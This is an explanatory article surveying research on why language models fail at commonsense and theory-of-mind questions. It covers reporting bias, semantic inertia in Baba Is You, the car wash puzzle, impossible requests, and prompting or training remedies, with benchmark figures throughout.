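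People also found the backward questions hard, scoring 82% when the character's belief was true and 72% when it was false. GPT-4 scored 86% and 53%. In one story, an octopus opens an oyster, revealing that it is empty, before a pearl diver named Mei dives down to collect it. The expected answer is that Mei still believes the oyster contains a pearl, but a reader can't be sure she didn't see the octopus open it.

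A worked example raised GPT-4's score on actions from 79% to 98%. On backward questions, it raised accuracy from 53% to 85% when the character's belief was false but lowered it from 86% to 68% when the belief was true. The example was a false-belief story, so it may have taught GPT-4 both how to do the task and to expect a mistaken character.

BigToM also helps explain the low scores on SimpleToM. In Chung and colleagues' test, GPT-5.6 Luna got 92.0% of BigToM's action questions right. It got at most about 62% of SimpleToM's behavior questions right, since these made up half of the questions behind its 31.0% score. Unlike SimpleToM, BigToM's action questions come with a statement of whether the person noticed the change. Luna may therefore have less trouble predicting an action from a belief than realizing, without a prompt, that someone's ignorance matters. It may also have seen BigToM during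 training, because the test has been public since 2023.

### Whether models reproduce the spread of human answers

Each question in SimpleToM and BigToM has one correct answer, but real people in the same situation do different things. Some researchers therefore have models take the place of participants in surveys and experiments, and compare the models' responses with those of the real participants.

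The models often get the overall pattern right. In a consumer survey that varied brands and promotions, *Beyond Averages* (2026) reports correlations above 0.85 across conditions between several models' brand choices and people's. But when predicting whether someone would buy anything at all, most models either gave the same answer every time or reversed the human pattern. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) notes that earlier simulations sometimes predicted the direction of an effect correctly but not its strength.

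Models' simulated answers usually vary much less than people's real answers. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) examines a model called Socrates-DPO on results from social science experiments. For the typical outcome, the standard deviation of the model's answers was 0.49 times that of the human answers. For 28 outcomes, the model produced the same answer for every simulated participant. The paper also compares models with people on three other datasets, including a US election survey. Across the four datasets, models used fewer of the available response options than people did on 75% to 99% of items.

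Asking one model the same question many times doesn't reproduce the variety of answers that different people give. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) describes a model that rated people's abilities after reading sentences with "only" or "even". The researchers set its sampling temperature, which controls how random its choices are, to a level that many expect to produce humanlike variety, but it still gave the highest possible rating every time for sentences with "only". Repeated answers from one model mostly vary around a single judgment, whereas different people may interpret the same sentence differently.

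Models favor the most common answer more strongly than people do. *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026) reports that when people and models completed analogies, the most common answer made up 64% of people's responses and 85% of the models'.

How much this matters depends on the purpose. The most common reaction is the best single guess about what a character will do next, but it doesn't show how many people would do something else. In Opper's poll about the car wash, 71.5% of people chose "drive", so a simulation in which everyone chose "drive" would get the majority right but miss more than a quarter of the answers. For similar reasons, *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) recommends using simulated participants to screen hypotheses quickly and real ones to measure the size of an effect.

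## Why models fail to use what they know, and what helps

GPT-5 can usually tell that the shopper Mary doesn't know about the mold in her can of chips, but it wrongly answers more than a third of the questions about what people in her position will do next. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it. Researchers have several explanations for failures like these, which lead to different predictions about which questions models should miss and whether larger models should do better.

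### What people leave unwritten

Lenat doubted that a machine could learn common sense by reading, because writers leave out whatever is obvious. In 2013 Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme described a statistical form of this problem, reporting bias, which means that how often something appears in text is a poor guide to how often it occurs in life. For example, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) note in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* that "people murder" is more likely in text than "people breathe". According to *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022), people mostly report what is unusual because they share most of their knowledge and try to communicate efficiently.

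If reporting bias explains the failures, models should do worst on the most obvious facts, and learning the patterns of text more closely shouldn't help. Colors can test this. "Green banana" appears more often than "yellow banana" in Google's collection of scanned books, and RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, ranked green as the most likely color for most bananas. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) concluded that reporting bias makes text-only models "inherently limited".

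Within a year, larger text-only models did much better. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked models for the typical colors of 521 objects. Choosing the color that appears most often with an object's name in the scanned books gave the right answer 36.3% of the time. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, got 64.9% right after five worked examples. For objects with only one typical color, such as carrots, it got 80.8%, compared with 43.9% for the word counts. Larger versions of PaLM also agreed more with people and slightly less with the counts.

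The counts covered only phrases of two or three words, so PaLM may have learned the colors from longer passages. But that would mean the obvious facts were in the text after all.

Reporting bias hurts models more when people leave out a whole kind of information. Captions rarely mention where objects are relative to each other, how many there are, what is missing, or what happened before or after. Kamath and colleagues estimate that only 0.1% of the captions in LAION, a huge set of captioned web images, describe a spatial relation such as "left of". OpenCLIP models, which were trained on LAION, chose the right relation out of four only 26% to 31% of the time, and neither more data nor more parameters helped.

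However, OpenAI's o1 scored 97.6% on the same questions. It also scored 97.0% on questions about before and after, but only 64.7% on questions about what an object is not, where people scored 100%. OpenAI doesn't publish its training data, so outsiders can't tell whether o1 improved because of scale or better data. The title's claim about scale is well supported for OpenCLIP, but much less so for language models in general.

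Reporting bias also can't fully explain the car wash mistake. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that the car might have to go into the car wash and still chose "walk", so it wasn't missing the fact.

### When a familiar pattern wins

Tang attributes models' mistakes on BrainBench to patterns that are usually reliable. Models have learned from millions of examples that people walk to nearby places, and they follow this pattern even when they have a fact that should overrule it. If Tang is right, mistakes should be most common where the usual answer is wrong and become rarer as the misleading cue gets weaker.

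The way models' answers changed with the distance to the car wash fits this well. Li and colleagues also found that hiding or altering the distance in the question moved all seven open models toward driving. Altering the goal, which is the reason the car has to be there, had smaller effects in no consistent direction.

In another experiment, the question included a clause that stated the requirement, for example that the couch is far too heavy to carry. This raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy by 16 percentage points more than an irrelevant clause about the couch's gray cover did, so Llama could often use the fact when the question supplied it. Models that rarely missed requirements gained less.

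It is too easy to explain any mistake by a habit after seeing it. All ten models tested on CORE-100 acted on nonexistent requirements more often than they missed real ones. A habit of recommending walking can't explain why a model recommends driving to the car wash just to buy a gift card. A second habit of choosing the cautious option could, but two opposite habits could together explain almost any result. Researchers could test the explanation better by specifying in advance which answer the habit favors.

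### Semantic inertia

In *Code over Words*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) built such a test around the puzzle game *Baba Is You*. The player moves around a grid of objects and words, and three words in a row can form a rule. While "wall is stop" is in place, walls block the player, but pushing one of the words aside breaks the rule and lets the player walk through the walls. Under "lava is safe", lava is harmless, and under "wall is you", the player controls the walls. Xu and colleagues use the term semantic inertia for a model's tendency to follow a word's ordinary meaning when the current rules contradict it.

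In their first experiment, they gave nine open models 45 situations and measured the probability of each possible next move:

ΔP = P(move that follows from the rules) − P(move that ordinary meanings suggest)

A negative score means that the ordinary meaning won. The models received the rules once in English and once as code.

| Model | ΔP with rules in English | ΔP with rules as code |
|---|---|---|
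| Pythia 160M | 0.155 | 0.018 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.030 | 0.091 |
| Pythia 12B | −0.112 | 0.180 |
| Qwen 0.6B | 0.484 | 0.098 |
| Qwen 8B | 0.172 | 0.160 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.089 | 0.252 |
| Llama 3 1B | −0.098 | 0.091 |
| Llama 3 8B | −0.157 | 0.223 |
| Llama 3 70B | −0.183 | 0.290 |

In all three families, larger models scored lower with English and higher with code. Xu and colleagues think that larger models have learned stronger associations with words like "lava", and that code weakens these associations.

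Larger models clearly did worse on this test, but that may not mean they understand the rules less well. The best score with English came from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, and it is hard to believe that this model understands the rules better than one fifty times its size. The test also covered only a single move, with no written reasoning. When models had to play whole levels with counterintuitive rules, the larger ones mostly did as well as the smaller ones or better. With chain-of-thought prompting, Qwen2.5-72B solved 20.0% of those levels and Qwen2.5-7B solved 6.7%.

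The whole game was still very hard for them:

| Player | Ordinary rules | Counterintuitive rules | Rules the player must change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, after a tutorial video | 95.6% | 82.2% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, listing its moves | 62.2% | 13.3% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, writing a program to solve the level | 71.1% | 31.1% | 28.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with a search program, after ordinary training | 88.9% | 60.0% | 48.0% |
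| Qwen2.5-7B with a search program, after paired training | 93.3% | 75.6% | 62.0% |

The last row is the proposed remedy. Xu and colleagues trained the small Qwen model on about 600 pairs of examples. The two examples in each pair share a grid but have contradictory rules, such as walls that block the player and walls that don't. For each example, the model learns to write a program that calculates the effect of any move. Because the grids are identical, it can get both programs right only by using the rules. A conventional search algorithm then uses the model's program to look for a winning sequence of moves.

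Most of the difference between 13.3% and 75.6% is weak evidence about semantic inertia, because Gemini had no search program. The two Qwen rows are a fairer comparison. Paired training added 15.6 points on levels with counterintuitive rules and only 4.4 on ordinary ones, which is what we would expect if it taught the model to follow the rules. But there were only 45 levels of each kind, so the 15.6-point gain amounts to seven levels.

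### How people do on misleading questions

People also did worse when the rules contradicted ordinary meanings, losing 13 points, though Gemini lost 49 when it listed its moves. In Opper's poll, 28.5% of people chose to walk to the car wash. The people who rated CORE-100 did much better, perhaps because they were trained volunteers answering carefully chosen questions, but their mistakes tended in the same direction as the models'.

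Some of the models' mistakes may come directly from people. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey by Song, Han and Goodman (2026), covers research in which models favored information that fit what they had already read, gave too much weight to whatever came first, and changed their answers when the wording changed. People have the same biases. The survey attributes the models' biases partly to the text they learn from and partly to the human ratings that developers use in later training. It also attributes some effects of word order to the transformer's design.

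A question that misleads both people and models is therefore weak evidence that models lack something people have. The bigger puzzle is why models do much worse than people on some of these questions, such as the levels with counterintuitive rules.

### Separate facts or shared structure

Another explanation is that models memorize individual facts and examples instead of what they have in common. If so, they should do well on familiar cases and much worse on new combinations. The Alice problem fits this, since changing the number of brothers and sisters greatly changed some models' accuracy. Sobotka and colleagues' results also fit, since larger models memorized facts faster but were weaker at inductive generalization.

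But the same experiment showed that models can learn categories just by predicting text. Xu and colleagues found something similar with their specially trained Qwen model, which solved 76.4% of levels like those in its training, 74.3% of levels with new layouts, and 72.4% of levels with new combinations of rules, such as walls that melt. A system that had only memorized levels would have done much worse on the new ones. Qwen2.5-72B, which had no such training, solved 48.2% of the levels with new combinations.

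Memorization therefore seems to depend on training and not to be a fixed limit of neural networks. It also doesn't explain why a model would point out that a request is impossible and then carry it out.

### Competence and performance

Linguists distinguish competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what they do on a particular occasion. A test measures only performance. In one request written by Wu and colleagues, a model has to work out how many trips a worker needs to carry 300 kilograms of sand in an open funnel, and what the trips will cost. The sand would run straight out, but an instruction to ignore the funnel's weight makes the request sound like an arithmetic exercise, and a model might reasonably treat it as one.

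To test whether the models lacked the knowledge, Wu and colleagues took the cases where four of them had noticed a problem and complied anyway. They removed the story and asked only whether the impossible part was possible. The models got between 90.1% and 96.5% of these questions right. Wu and colleagues conclude that the wording of the requests had suppressed knowledge the models already had.

This conclusion goes further than the experiment supports, because the researchers rechecked only cases where the models had already shown that they recognized the problem. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed a problem but complied anyway in 13.2% of its answers. In another 41.1% it didn't mention the problem, and the experiment didn't cover those answers. The correct answer to every recheck was also that the thing was impossible, so a model inclined to say no would score well.

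Tests can also misjudge models because of how researchers ask and mark the questions. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* cites work by Melanie Sclar and colleagues in which changing only a prompt's formatting moved accuracy by as much as 76 points. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mark 480 answers under two sets of instructions. When the instructions mentioned the hidden requirement, GPT-5.4 applied it even to questions where it no longer held, and marked 95 of 96 correct answers to those questions wrong. With neutral instructions, it marked all 480 answers correctly.

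It makes little difference to someone who follows a model's advice whether the model lacked a fact or failed to use it. It matters more to developers, because a model that lacks the fact needs more training or a source to consult, while a better prompt may be enough if the model already has it.

### Whether one cause lies behind the failures

Song and colleagues look for causes that apply to many kinds of task. One is poor inhibitory control, or difficulty holding back a habitual response when the situation calls for another. This would explain semantic inertia, the walk to the car wash, and GPT-3.5's tendency to predict that characters in stories will be mistaken. Another is limited working memory. Older information interferes with retrieving updates much more in models than in people, which could make it harder for models to track where a cup is now.

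The survey lists three proposed causes of these weaknesses. Training to predict the next word rewards completing familiar patterns, a network's attention may spread too thinly over a complicated task, and models learn from text without acting in the world and seeing the results.

These proposals connect failures that otherwise look unrelated, but they are too general to predict which tasks a model will fail. Models trained partly on next-word prediction include some that fail to combine two rearrangements of five objects and others that track 1,000 room swaps in writing. The survey calls the weaknesses fundamental and usually intrinsic to the design of LLMs. That is hard to reconcile with how much some of these weaknesses have shrunk while the basic design has stayed much the same.

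### Supplying missing knowledge

Larger models can help when the missing information is somewhere in the text, as they did with typical colors. If people rarely write it down, developers can ask them to. Kamath and colleagues asked people to caption 100 photographs. With ordinary instructions, 2 captions mentioned that something was absent and 2 mentioned what came before or after. When the instructions asked for this information, the numbers rose to 52 and 44.

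The researchers couldn't afford to build a large training set this way, so they tested the idea with existing counting questions. They trained LLaVA-1.5, an open model that can interpret images, on 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting. Its counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, compared with 50.7% after the same amount of training on its usual data. The improvement was modest, and LLaVA still scored far below people.

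Training on images can also supply some of what text leaves out. In *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022), models trained on both images and text did better than text-only models on properties such as color, shape and material, though all of them still showed reporting bias. These results are for still images and small, old models. It is much less certain that video or a robot's own experience would help with questions about car washes or moldy chips, and the case for it rests mainly on how people learn.

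### Getting a model to check what a request requires

If a model has the relevant knowledge but doesn't use it, an instruction to check the requirements first may help. Wu and colleagues tried three such instructions on all 1,145 of their impossible requests:

| Instruction before the request | GLM-5.1 passed | DeepSeek V4 Pro passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9% | 13.4% |
| Check whether the tools, materials and conditions make the task possible | 57.4% | 42.5% |
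| Give a verdict on whether it is possible, then stop or continue | 43.8% | 32.1% |
| Warning that the request may contain an impossible premise | 47.8% | 34.7% |

With the first instruction, the share of cases in which GLM-5.1 ignored the problem fell from 27.1% to 0.4%. But it still failed about 43% of the time, apparently mostly because it complied anyway or noticed the problem too late.

These gains are probably larger than a user would see. Every request in the test is impossible, so an instruction that makes a model more likely to object to any request can only raise its score. Li and colleagues checked for this with their paired questions. When they told four models to list the conditions necessary for the goal, selectivity changed by between −0.04 and +0.03. Only one of the 12 combinations of model and prompt in their main analysis produced a statistically reliable improvement, a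 gain of 0.04 when DeepSeek-R1 broke the goal into steps.

On the larger set of questions, the same instruction to list conditions raised the share that Llama 4 Scout answered correctly every time from 51.2% to 57.8%. But the improvement came from questions where the requirement didn't apply. On those where it did, Llama's score fell from 66.9% to 57.0%.

In another prompt, Li and colleagues told DeepSeek-R1 to imagine that the most prominent object or place was unavailable. This lowered its selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53, because the model began to apply requirements that weren't there.

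A prompt that works well alone may also fail as part of a longer one, as happened in the follow-up to Jo's car wash experiment. Instructions to check first are therefore most useful where impossible requests are common or damaging, and where some extra caution does little harm.

Longer reasoning has had mixed results on this problem. It raised accuracy on BrainBench by only about three points, and chain-of-thought prompting lowered many older models' scores on generics. In *Baba Is You*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 57.8% of ordinary levels, using an average of about 1,200 tokens of reasoning, but only 13.3% of levels with counterintuitive rules, where it averaged about 3,300. Reminding a model what a character knows helped much more on SimpleToM, but this requires someone to know which reminder the model needs.

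Training on examples can make the check automatic. Pairs seem better suited to this than single questions, for the same reason they make better tests. How far the benefit spreads is less clear. When Deveci and colleagues trained a model on logic puzzles, it got better at similar puzzles but not at everyday generics.

### Keeping track of the steps

Models sometimes find all the relevant facts but fail to combine them. Longer reasoning helps a great deal with this. Lee's Qwen model, for example, could rarely combine two rearrangements until it wrote out its steps. Keeping an explicit record of the situation can also help, as it did for strong models using ProRAC, although weaker ones sometimes made copying mistakes.

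An external program is more reliable still, provided the model describes the problem correctly. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, GPT-4o wrote a program to simulate *Baba Is You*, and a planner used it to choose moves. The planner solved 13.3% of the levels with counterintuitive rules when GPT-4o had one attempt at writing the program, and 53.3% when it could test and correct the program.

A planner can't add a requirement that the model left out of its description. If the model doesn't specify that the car must be at the car wash, even a perfect planner may send the person there on foot.

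### Whether the gap will last

Davis and Marcus argued in 2015 that statistical learning from text would not be enough for commonsense reasoning. In 2023, Lenat and Marcus proposed combining language models with a system like Cyc that reasons from explicit knowledge. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes a related case in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), discussing why AI doesn't "think" or "reason" as people do and how to measure it better. Another Quanta article, *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), described the science as "far from settled".

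The opposing view is that each failure the critics list disappears within one or two model generations. Liu and colleagues similarly argued that it was misleading to criticize larger models based on results from small ones.

Scores on individual tests mostly support this view. Accuracy on Winograd sentences rose from 72.5% to 90.1% within six months in 2019. Models overcame the supposedly inherent limit on learning colors from text in less than a year. On SimpleBench, the best models scored half as high as humans in 2024 and slightly higher than humans in September 2026.

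Results on the requests that Wu and colleagues wrote are harder to interpret, because Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were among the four models that the researchers used to select difficult requests. Opus 4.6, from February 2026, passed 44.5% of the time, and Opus 4.7, from April, passed 54.8%. GPT-5.4, from March, passed 41.2%, and GPT-5.5, from April, passed 45.5%. The selection put the two newer models at a disadvantage, so their real progress was probably larger than these scores show.

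The improvement also varied by model and type of request. Opus gained about 14 points on requests that violate time or biology, such as studying tomorrow to raise yesterday's exam score, but only 3 on requests in which a tool lacks a necessary property, like the open funnel. GPT gained 1 point on the first type and 16 on the second.

Critics and optimists disagree partly about what counts as the same failure. Claude Opus 4.6 never made the original car wash mistake in Opper's test, but the more general mistake of overlooking that something has to be present was still common among models five months later. Critics can cite the general weakness and optimists the solved examples, and both would be reporting the scores accurately.

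The two sides are also not always talking about the same kind of system. PaLM's results with colors count against a strong version of Davis and Marcus's claim, because PaLM had learned only from text. Progress since then is weaker evidence against their claim, because many leading models now also learn from images and from attempting problems with checkable answers, and can write and run programs. If these additions caused much of the improvement, then text alone may not have been enough, even if the gap closes.
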